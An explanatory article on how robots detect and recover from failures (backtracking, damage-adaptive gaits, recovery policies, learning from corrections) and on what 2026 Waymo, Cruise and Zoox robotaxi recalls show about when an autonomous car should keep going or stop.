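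Manufacturers will have to report to the state every quarter on technicians' response times, immobilised vehicles and fleet-wide failures. The law doesn't require them to report how often their vehicles ask for help, how long they wait for an answer or how often the answer is wrong.

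## How can a robot recover and carry on with its task?

Remote help takes up a person's time, and many failures are small enough for the robot to fix on its own. A robot arm that drops a sponge, for example, can usually pick it up again. Recovery methods differ mainly in what they depend on. The simplest depend on a standard routine helping regardless of what went wrong, while others need a stock of practised movements, a model trained on past failures, or a correct explanation of the current one.

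### Clear the map, turn, wait, back up

A mobile robot in a corridor may stop because its map shows no way through. By default, the open-source navigation package Nav2 then works through a fixed sequence:

1. It erases the obstacles recorded in its maps, in case one of them was a person who has since walked away.
2. It turns by 90 degrees, so that its sensors cover a new direction.
3. It waits five seconds for people or vehicles to move.
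4. It backs up 30 cm to get out of a tight corner.

After each step the robot tries to reach its goal again, and after six unsuccessful retries it reports a failure. The routine works without diagnosing the problem, so it can help with causes that nobody foresaw. It can also do harm, because erasing the map may remove a glass door that the robot's sensors can detect from only one angle.

Trying again helps only if something is different the second time. If an arm succeeds in 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a second try raises its success rate to 96%. If half of the failures instead have a lasting cause, such as a table that is too high, a second try raises the rate only to about 89%, and further tries can't raise it above 90%.

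### Retracing the arm's path

When a robot runs a learned policy, small errors can compound. *π*0.6* (2025), a post by Physical Intelligence, a company that builds vision-language-action models, explains that a small error, such as a missed grasp, puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make a bigger error. *Failing Forward* (2026) adds that models trained only on successful actions often can't recover from an erroneous state, because they haven't been trained to correct one.

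The arm can at least move back to a more familiar position. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026), a small network reads the policy's internal features, much as SAFE does, and estimates the chance that the rollout will fail. When that estimate exceeds a threshold, a controller pauses the policy, reverses the arm's recent movements for 25 to 150 steps, and lets the unchanged policy try again. It can do this up to three times per rollout. The controller reverses the arm's actual movements rather than the policy's commands. If the arm had pushed against the table without moving, reversing the commands would send it along a path it had never taken.

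The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Long, another name for the ten simulated household tasks in LIBERO-10.

| Policy | Without backtracking | With backtracking | Net cut in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

Extra time doesn't explain the gains, because both versions had the same time limit, twice the usual one. The gain of 1.6 percentage points for π0.5 is probably too high, because Landeg and Tambe chose the controller's settings using three of the five sets of test runs. On the other two sets, π0.5 gained only 0.7 points, while the other two policies kept their gains. On three groups of shorter tasks, most of the nine changes were small, and three were slightly negative.

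Retracing moves the arm back but doesn't restore the scene. A cup that has rolled away stays where it is, and the arm may knock over something else on its way back. All of these tests took place in simulation.

### Walking with a broken leg

Backtracking also assumes that the robot's body still works. In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues damaged a six-legged robot to see whether it could find a new way to walk. Beforehand, a computer had simulated the intact robot and stored about 13,000 gaits, which varied in how long each leg touched the ground. For each combination of contact times, it kept the fastest gait it found.

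After the damage, the robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures how fast it really moves. If the predicted speed was 0.30 m/s but the robot reaches only 0.05 m/s, it lowers its predictions for similar gaits, which probably rely on the same leg, and tries one from a part of the map with higher predicted speeds. It stops when a gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any other. A measured 0.25 m/s would be enough if the robot predicted no more than 0.27 m/s for any untested gait.

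The kinds of damage included a leg without power, a leg missing its lower half, and two missing legs. The robot usually found a working gait in under two minutes and no more than about a dozen short trials, without identifying which part had broken. Most of the work took place in advance, on a computer. The method can only choose from stored gaits, so it would fail if none of them suited the damage.

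Each trial in that work also assumed a fresh start in open space. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) removed this assumption by choosing trials that also moved the robot around obstacles towards its goal. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) instead trained a four-legged robot's policy in simulations with varied friction, loads and motor strength, along with a second network that infers such conditions from the robot's recent movements. The robot can then adjust within a fraction of a second, but only to changes that resemble the simulated ones.

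### Policies that learn to recover

A robot can have one policy for its task and another for getting out of trouble. In *Recovery RL* (2021), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues switched between the two with a learned risk estimate $Q_{\text{risk}}(s, a)$, roughly the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ will soon lead to a violation such as a collision:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s, a_{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a_{\text{recovery}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

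If the risk limit $\varepsilon$ is 10%, an arm may reach past a glass while the estimated risk is 4%. If the next proposed movement has an estimated risk of 15%, the recovery policy takes over and pulls the arm back. On a real robot, the method achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the best alternative. The risk estimate has to learn from examples of violations, so it covers dangers that the developers already know about.

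*Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a recovery policy that doesn't need examples of danger. It estimates how densely the training data cover each state and moves the robot towards denser regions, for example after someone pushes the arm. This works if familiar states are also safe and the robot can reach them by moving its own body.

For legged robots, getting up after a fall is a recovery task of its own. Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter (2019) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to do this in simulation, with separate policies for righting itself, standing up and walking, and a fourth that chose between them. *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the real robot got up in under five seconds and succeeded in more than 97% of over 100 tests. Fall recovery is well suited to training in simulation because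 the goal is always the same and the simulator can start the robot in any position.

A robot cannot practise for a situation nobody foresaw. In single-life reinforcement learning, which Chen, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *You Only Live Once* (2022), a robot has to complete an unfamiliar task in one continuous attempt, with nobody to reset it. Their method rewards the robot for returning to states like those in its earlier data, with larger rewards for states closer to completing the task. ROAM, from *Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2023), instead chooses among the robot's existing behaviours at every step, picking the one it expects to work best in the current state, and keeps adjusting them. With ROAM, a real four-legged robot moved forward with roller skates on its feet.

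### From a dropped cup to a new plan

Sometimes the robot must identify what went wrong before it can recover. If a cup is missing from the gripper, the arm may have dropped it or never picked it up, and the cup will be in a different place in each case. REFLECT, the 2023 system that came with the RoboFail collection, was an early attempt to use a language model to diagnose such failures from the robot's own record.

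Suppose a robot has to put a cup in the sink and drops it on the way:

1. **Alarm.** The gripper closes completely although it should be holding a cup. (REFLECT itself starts from the record of a failed attempt, so the alarm would have to come from a separate monitor.)
2. **Record.** Software converts camera images, depth and sound into short written descriptions of the moments when something changed, such as "cup inside gripper", "sound of an object falling" and "gripper empty, cup on floor".
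3. **Explanation.** The language model checks the steps in order. "Pick up the cup" succeeded, while "put the cup in the sink" did not. It then searches the record before the failed step and concludes that the cup fell while the robot was moving. If every step had succeeded and the task had still failed, it would look for a mistake in the plan.
4. **New plan.** From the explanation and the current scene, the model writes new steps: go to the cup, pick it up, carry it to the sink and put it in.
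5. **Check.** The robot compares the result of each new step with what the step should have achieved. The cup now lies on its side, so the old grasp may not work.

In simulation, about 80% of the new plans completed the task. Like other methods that work from written descriptions, REFLECT can fail if the camera software misses the cup. The robot can also fail with a correct plan if its arm can't carry out a step, such as picking up a cup that is lying down.

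*Recova* (2026) addresses this second problem by expanding the set of skills. A language-model agent develops recovery behaviours in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot's real surroundings, because practising failures on real hardware requires frequent resets and can damage objects. The robot then tests and refines the behaviours in contact with real objects. When no stored recovery fits, a person demonstrates one, which the robot can reuse in later failures.

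### Training on corrections and failures

A policy can also learn recovery as part of the task, without a separate system. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a model on demonstrations, its own successful and failed attempts, and corrections. For the corrections, a person took over when the robot made a mistake and showed it how to recover.

Copying all of this data would teach the robot to repeat its mistakes. The company therefore trained a second model, called a value function, to estimate how many steps remain until the task is complete. A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps. If $V$ is minus the number of remaining steps, the advantage of the actions over the next $N$ steps is

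$$A = V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t) - N$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$. Suppose the robot has 100 steps to go. If it has 90 to go after ten steps, the advantage is −90 + 100 − 10 = 0, which is normal progress. If it misses its grasp and then has 130 to go, the advantage is −40. If it spends the next ten steps on a good new grasp that leaves 95 to go, the advantage is −95 + 130 − 10 = +25. The recovery therefore counts as good behaviour even though it follows a mistake.

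In training, the policy receives each action with a label, which is positive if the action's advantage was above a threshold. Human corrections are always labelled positive. When the robot works, the policy always receives the positive label, so it favours actions like those labelled positive in training. The value function can also link a failure to an earlier mistake. If the robot grips an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle, the problem appears only when it tries to insert the holder, but the value estimate should already drop at the grasp.

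On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as a version trained without the robot's own experience, and it failed about half as often. The company collected 600 autonomous attempts at assembling boxes and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. Most of the remaining box failures happened because the robot ran out of time, so a slow recovery could still count as a failure.

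Amin and colleagues report success and speed but no separate recovery rate, so the model may have become better at recovering or may have made fewer mistakes. One experiment clearly showed a reduction in mistakes. The researchers laid out a T-shirt so that the earlier model often made the mistake of folding it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without corrections, the model succeeded 97% of the time. People still had to judge the attempts, step in and reset the scene, so the robot wasn't learning entirely on its own.

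Later work may reduce the training needed. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method that speeds up precise tasks with a few hours of data. The company's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general model that performs as well as models fine-tuned for single tasks, which would avoid separate training for each task.

### Remembering what didn't work

Without memory, a policy that fails to open a fridge from the left will often try the left again, because the closed door looks the same as before. *MEM* (2026) gives Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model a video memory of up to 54 seconds and a written memory that covers a longer period. In training, the researchers kept each failed attempt in the video memory when they showed the model the correction, so it could learn to change its approach after a failure.

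The tests used fridges whose doors didn't show which way they opened, and chopsticks on a table at an unfamiliar height. The model with memory adapted much better than a memoryless model trained on the same corrections. Each policy had only ten rollouts per task, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The written memory, by contrast, leaves out failed attempts. When the researchers instead gave the model a full list of past instructions, repeated failures produced entries such as "pick up bowl" three times in a row. Human demonstrations rarely contain such repetitions, so the list was unfamiliar input and performance fell.

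*PhysMem* (2026) proposes that a robot store its experience outside the policy, leaving the policy's weights unchanged, and verify each lesson before committing to it. Verification matters because a robot can infer a false rule from one failure. For example, an arm that fails to lift a wet glass may store "glasses are too heavy" when the problem was its grip.

### How often do arms recover unaided?

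A cheap robot arm fails often enough that researchers can study recovery without staging failures. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) trained four policies on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks and ran 320 trials on a real arm with imprecise motors and loose joints. They counted how often a policy recovered after something went wrong.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
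|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56% | 8 of 26 | 31% |
| Wall-X | 51% | 8 of 39 | 21% |
| ACT | 34% | 2 of 31 | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 33% | 1 of 31 | 3% |

The counts are too small to rank the top two. With eight recoveries in 26 opportunities, π0.5's true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 52%. Its recovery rate also varied by task. It recovered in six of 12 cases when packing snacks into a box, but in none of eight when sorting coloured blocks. Yu and Qiu don't explain in detail what they counted as an opportunity to recover, and they counted none in some failed trials, so other researchers might count differently.

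Companies that use such models at work still rely on people for the remaining cases. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two of its partners. Ultra's robots packed real orders in a customer's warehouse for a full shift "at 96.4% autonomy". If that is a share of working time, people helped for about 17 minutes in eight hours. Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, halved human interventions per load by adding its own data to the model's early training. These are the companies' own figures, and Ultra does not say how typical its shift was.

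### From 80% to 92.6%

A complete system needs a task policy, a monitor and a way to recover. Let $S$ be the policy's success rate without help, $d$ the share of failures the monitor detects in time, and $r$ the share of those that the robot repairs. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate and $h$ the share of false alarms that ruin a rollout that would have succeeded. The new success rate is

$$S' = S + (1 - S)\,d\,r - S\,f\,h$$

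If a robot succeeds in 80% of rollouts, and it detects 90% of failures and repairs 70% of those, recovery raises its success rate by 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 12.6 percentage points, to 92.6%. If the monitor also raises an alarm in 10% of the rollouts that would have succeeded, and the interruption ruins one in five of these, false alarms lower the success rate by 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.6 points, to 91%.

The same monitor and recovery method would lower the success rate of a better policy. If the policy already succeeds 98% of the time, repairing its few failures adds only 1.3 points while false alarms subtract 2.0, so success falls to 97.3%. Landeg and Tambe make the same calculation for π0.5 on a set of easy tasks, where the policy succeeds 124 times for every failure. Ruining just 1% of those successes would outweigh repairing every failure. They observed such a drop on the harder tasks, where backtracking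 with a lower alarm threshold and longer retreats reduced π0.5's success rate by 1.9 points instead of raising it by 1.6.

The 70% repair rate in the example is also optimistic. At 30%, close to π0.5's rate on the cheap arm, success would reach only 85.4% before accounting for false alarms. Developers also cannot measure $d$ and $r$ on separate systems and multiply them, because a failure detected too late may be beyond repair.

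### Failures that researchers chose

In most tests of recovery, researchers select or stage the failures. This makes the tests repeatable, but researchers are likely to choose failures that their method can represent and their robot can physically repair. *CARE* (2026) notes that most benchmarks start each task from a preset state and offer little support for testing recovery from a failure partway through. It introduces a benchmark that tests this kind of recovery in two-armed robots.

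| Test | Source of the failures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Six-legged robot | Damage by the researchers | Real robot |
| REFLECT | Mostly staged by the researchers | Simulation and real robot |
| *MEM* | Policy's own mistakes in two chosen situations | Real robot |
| Landeg and Tambe | Policies' own mistakes | Simulation |
| Yu and Qiu | Policies' own mistakes | Real robot |
| Amin and colleagues | Policy's own mistakes, plus one chosen starting position | Real robots |
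| Physical Intelligence's partners | Whatever happened at work | Customers' sites |

Results are more modest for unplanned failures than for REFLECT's staged ones, where 80% of the plans worked. Backtracking removed between 19% and 48% of failures on the hardest tasks, the best policy on the low-cost arm recovered about 31% of the time, and training on experience roughly halved failures. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show exactly how much staging the failures inflates a result.

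Even an unplanned failure may not be a corner case. A missed grasp in a familiar kitchen is an ordinary mistake, and the policy's developers can collect hundreds of examples of it. Only the robots at the customers' sites faced whatever situations arose, and the partners don't report recovery rates for the rare ones. A better test would withhold whole types of failure while the recovery system is being developed, then let people who hadn't worked on it choose when to introduce them.

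### When trying again is dangerous

A robot can easily retry an action if the failed attempt left things as they were. For example, an arm that misses a block can reach for it again. But a robot can't reverse its movements to undo pouring coffee, cutting a cable, dropping a glass or releasing a parcel from a drone over the wrong garden.

False alarms are much more serious for such actions. Suppose a robot pours coffee successfully 95% of the time, and its monitor catches 90% of failures but also flags 5% of successes, perhaps because black coffee is hard to see in a black mug. In 1,000 pours, the monitor will correctly flag 45 failures and wrongly flag about 48 full mugs. If the robot pours again after every alarm, more than half of its second pours will overflow the mug.

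The risk also adds up over repeated attempts. If each try at reaching past a glass has a 2% chance of knocking it over, the robot has an 18% chance of knocking it over at least once in ten tries. Limiting the number of retries helps, but the limit should depend on the possible damage. A robot may reasonably try six times to find a way down a corridor, but forcing a stuck drawer that many times may break it.

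Developers can mark irreversible steps in advance and require more evidence before the robot repeats one. The coffee robot could weigh the mug to check whether it is full, whatever its colour. Developers can also place the strictest check before the action, when a monitor such as ReAP can still stop it. If the robot can't tell whether the first attempt worked, it should leave the mug alone and ask a person.

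## What do robotaxi fleets show about going on and about stopping?

A robotaxi in a corner case can drive on when it should stop, or it can stop or pull over when it should keep going or stay where it is. Reducing one of these mistakes often increases the other. Suppose driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping for a puddle. The car should then stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds about 1%, even though nearly all the stops near that threshold will be for puddles. A needless stop does little harm on an empty street, but much more if an ambulance is behind the car.

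Recall filings are the most detailed public record of cars that kept going when they should not have. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must report the defect and its planned fix to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. Robotaxi companies usually own their cars and update the software remotely, so a recall rarely takes the cars off the road.

### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to the report Waymo submitted to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood washed the car off the road. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster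 roads they might "slow but not stop" for a flooded lane.

This car detected the water but its software responded wrongly, so a better flood detector wouldn't have saved it. The filing gives no reason for the response, but one plausible reason is that a car stopped in its lane on a fast road may be hit from behind.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods. This narrowed the operational design domain but didn't change how a car would respond to deep water. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report because the first one didn't describe a final remedy. Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets, so the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. By October, the company said it had fixed the problem.

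### Closed freeway lanes, April to November

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times in 2026. The table draws on Waymo's amended filing for its June recall (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) and on accounts of its November filing in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, and Rivers (2026).

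| Date | Entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | New restrictions, a recall of 3,871 vehicles, and new software in all of them by 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | New limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Further limits on 10–11 November and a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

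After the first group of entries into freeway construction zones, each new group followed an attempted repair. In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs for a closed ramp. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs in May, with police chasing it, and that he expected to die (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

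The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote helpers more ways to assist a car that had entered a zone. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. In this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on so that nobody can pass. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder. Several officers had to block it with their cars, and the police had no contact with the company about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker's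 *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him but that he stayed behind the police.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV will review the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other US markets. The company filed the recall on 19 November without a final remedy.

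### A school-bus rule that stopped working

American drivers must wait for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove past them while children could still be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an existing software feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and to a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The new predictions could cause the software to wrongly treat a waiting car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way.

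Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations, including at least five after Waymo had told it about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In one case, a student was still in the road. The fix reached the cars gradually, so some of the five may have involved cars that didn't have it yet, but that can't explain later cases. NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering about 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026). Most of the violations came after the remedy, according to The Straits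 Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The update may still have reduced violations, even though most of them came after it. The faulty behaviour lasted about eight weeks before the update was complete, and about 50 weeks passed between then and the inquiry. At a constant rate, 86% of the violations would have come after the update. Most could therefore have come afterwards even if the rate had fallen sharply, especially since the fleet grew. The update also addressed only one cause. In the case that US accident investigators examined, a car passed a school bus after a remote helper gave it wrong information.

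### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo's second recall of 19 November also covered 4,488 vehicles. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic signalled by hand for a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The software had recognised the command but no longer followed it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo linked no other collision to this fault. It finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

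A monitor that scores each camera image separately would probably have missed the problem, because an image of a clear junction is ordinary. The car needed to keep the officer's command in memory, but it also needed a rule for when the command ends. Without one, it would block the junction if the officer walked away without signalling again.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in July 2026 after one of its cars drove into heavy smoke at an active emergency scene in Las Vegas. Its chief executive, Aicha Evans, discussed the incident with Moriarty (2026) in *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation*.

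California has tried to make some of these scenes easier for cars to recognise. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let emergency officials send companies a temporary "do not enter" zone. Cars inside must leave, and no others may enter. This works for a burning building, but a traffic break moves along the road and may end before anyone has drawn a zone around it.

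### When stopping or pulling over does the harm

The best-known case of a harmful fallback is the Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, but its software then misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 6 m. Pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition is usually sensible after a minor crash because it clears the lane, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this behaviour. According to a California State Assembly paper, it lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a human operator in California.

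Stopping can also harm people who have nothing to do with the car. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarises a Fast Company investigation based on hundreds of pages of city records. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, a stationary Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Firefighters on their way to the burning substation lost several minutes moving another stopped Waymo. In Wuhan, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in a single incident.

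Smaller obstructions happen on ordinary days. San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, and the city's emergency department logs dozens of incidents a month, including blockages and cars in cycle lanes. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, says such delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve. Police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call for support.

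### Which step failed?

The table sorts the main cases by the step at which the system failed. Some classifications are inferences, because the companies describe causes briefly or not at all. The cases involving gates and chains come from an earlier Waymo recall of 1,212 vehicles, reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*.

| Step | Case | Failure | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
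| Sensing | Gates and chains | Possibly missed thin barriers; no cause given | Went on |
| Recognising | Phoenix ramps | Missed the meaning of closure signs | Went on |
| Recognising | Police traffic break | Apparently treated police cars as slow traffic | Went on |
| Recognising | Cruise | Misclassified the impact | Pulled over |
| Recognising or choosing | Bay Area cones | Missed the closure or ranked other hazards above it | Went on |
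| Recognising or choosing | Zoox in smoke | No detailed cause known | Went on |
| Choosing a response | San Antonio flood | Only slowed for water it had detected | Went on |
| Choosing a response | School buses, 2025 | Ranked clearing the way above waiting | Went on |
| Choosing a response | San Francisco blackout | Waited for confirmation it could have done without | Stopped |
| Remembering | Hidden officer | Dropped a command it had obeyed | Went on |
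| Repairing | Closed lanes, October and November | Entries continued after new software and new limits | Went on |
| Repairing | School buses, 2026 | Violations continued after the update | Went on |

A sensing failure is the likely cause in only one row, and the evidence for that is weak. A runtime monitor that detects unfamiliar images might have helped with the smoke or the traffic break. It would have added little in San Antonio, where the car had already detected the water, or at the school buses, where it had already stopped. In those cases, the car needed a check on its decision, such as a rule that it must not pass an extended stop arm even if its planner proposes doing so.

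The table can't show which step fails most often, because companies choose how to describe a defect and a recall groups many events under one description.

### How much does one repair cover?

A closed freeway lane can present several different corner cases, because the closure can consist of a sign on a ramp, a row of cones, a construction vehicle or a moving line of police cars. The entries in October and November involved several of these forms, and the repeated failures suggest that each repair covered only some of them. This is some evidence for Koopman's heavy-tail argument that fixes covering few cases hardly improve safety.

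One part of the June update was a more general rule to slow down whenever the car might be in a construction zone. The rule can't help when a car detects no sign of a zone, and according to the November filing, cars could continue at high speed in a closed lane.

In the school-bus case, the feature for giving way to priority vehicles had caused no known problem of this kind until Waymo changed another part of the software. Koopman's calculations assumed that each fix removes one kind of surprise and adds none. If updates also create new kinds, developers can keep fixing failures without reducing the number of kinds that remain. They can reduce this risk by testing every release again on situations that earlier versions handled, but the tests have to include a wait at a school bus that is long enough for the car to switch from waiting to driving on.

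The hidden officer is a more hopeful example, because a car that remembers a command from one officer could also remember one from a flagger at a construction site. Hogan expects this kind of progress to come "recall by recall" as the cars encounter new social situations.

It is unclear whether the June update made closed-lane entries rarer. Waymo recorded 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These similar counts would suggest little improvement if freeway mileage had stayed the same, but the fleet had grown by 16%, and Waymo had expanded its service area in California in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. If its driverless freeway mileage had tripled, the entry rate per mile would have fallen by more than 70%. To settle this, Waymo would have to publish its freeway mileage and, ideally, the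 number of closures its cars passed correctly.

The entries also came in clusters. Five happened on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. If the three near Burlingame are among the eight in Waymo's filing, as their date suggests, these four days account for 18 of the 24 entries. Cars with identical software are likely to keep misreading the same closure until somebody intervenes, whereas a human driver may read it correctly even if the previous driver did not.

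This makes a quick response across the fleet valuable. Suppose all the entries on each of those days happened at the same closure. If Waymo had directed the other cars away as soon as the first one entered, it would have prevented up to 14 of the 18 entries without any improvement in the driving software. In a flood, the first car that detects deep water can likewise warn the rest.

### Crash rates and what they leave out

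Waymo's main defence is its crash record. In September 2026, it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. For such comparisons, analysts divide crashes of a given severity by miles driven, then compare that rate with the rate for human drivers in similar conditions. Similar conditions matter because city streets have more pedestrians and junctions than freeways. An average for all American roads would therefore be a poor benchmark for a robotaxi in San Francisco.

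The number of serious crashes is still small. If the 95% reduction refers to the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven by the end of June, its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and human drivers would be expected to have about 60. Allowing for chance, the underlying number for Waymo could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, a reduction of between 85% and 99%. This range doesn't account for errors in the human benchmark, and the calculation relies on the company's own analysis. Even so, the benchmark would have to be very wrong to explain the whole difference.

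A fleet's total crashes can rise while its crash rate falls if it drives more miles. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025. For example, if a fleet drives four times as far and its crash rate drops by a quarter, it has three times as many crashes.

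None of the 24 closed-lane entries caused a collision, so a crash rate doesn't distinguish them from safe driving. The same is true of the school-bus violations in the 2025 recall and the ambulance that waited 40 minutes. The rate does include a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, where a child ran out from behind a parked car. The Waymo slowed considerably before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. The car may have driven well in the circumstances, although NHTSA is still investigating whether it should have been more careful given that it was near a school.

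The absence of collisions in 24 entries also doesn't show that the entries were safe. By the formula for failure-free miles, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 12%, and one car at freeway speed could kill several construction workers. Because the entries were clustered, they are weaker evidence than 24 independent entries would be.

### What companies have to report

Cruise's first reports to regulators left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete reporting. Tesla says on its website that its robotaxis have caused no injuries, but NHTSA is investigating why it apparently failed to report crashes promptly (Condon, 2026, *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis*). Comparing the two companies' records would require knowing how many miles Tesla's cars have driven without a person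 on board and whether the crash reports are complete.

Events without a crash are even harder to count. The violations in Austin came to light partly because the school district's cameras recorded them and the district wrote to the regulator. A video of the traffic break on Interstate 280 spread widely online, but a car that enters an empty construction zone at night may have no witnesses outside the company. California's SB 1246 will add reports on immobilised vehicles, but only from 2028.

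A company that examines its logs carefully and reports what it finds will file more recalls than one that doesn't look, so more recalls don't necessarily mean a more dangerous fleet. Waymo calls its November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The school-bus filing partly supports that description, since the company found the first case through its own monitoring. But the fleet's last updates came eight weeks after that case, and robotaxis began entering closed lanes again within months of a remedy.

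San Francisco's city government considers robotaxis good in normal conditions but unreliable in unusual ones, and uses virtual boundaries to keep them away from large events. An Austin police officer quoted in the Fast Company investigation says that the cars don't always cause problems, but that when they do, they are much harder to deal with than a human driver.

These views are compatible with Waymo's crash figures, because a fleet can injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do and still obstruct an ambulance or repeat a dangerous mistake seven times in a day. California's restriction fits this evidence fairly well. It removes driverless cars from the freeways, where the closed-lane failures occurred, and leaves them on surface streets, where Waymo has most of its experience. Waymo has meanwhile continued to expand there. On 2 December, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access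 to teens in six US cities* reported that passengers aged 13 to 17 could now ride without an adult in cities including San Antonio.
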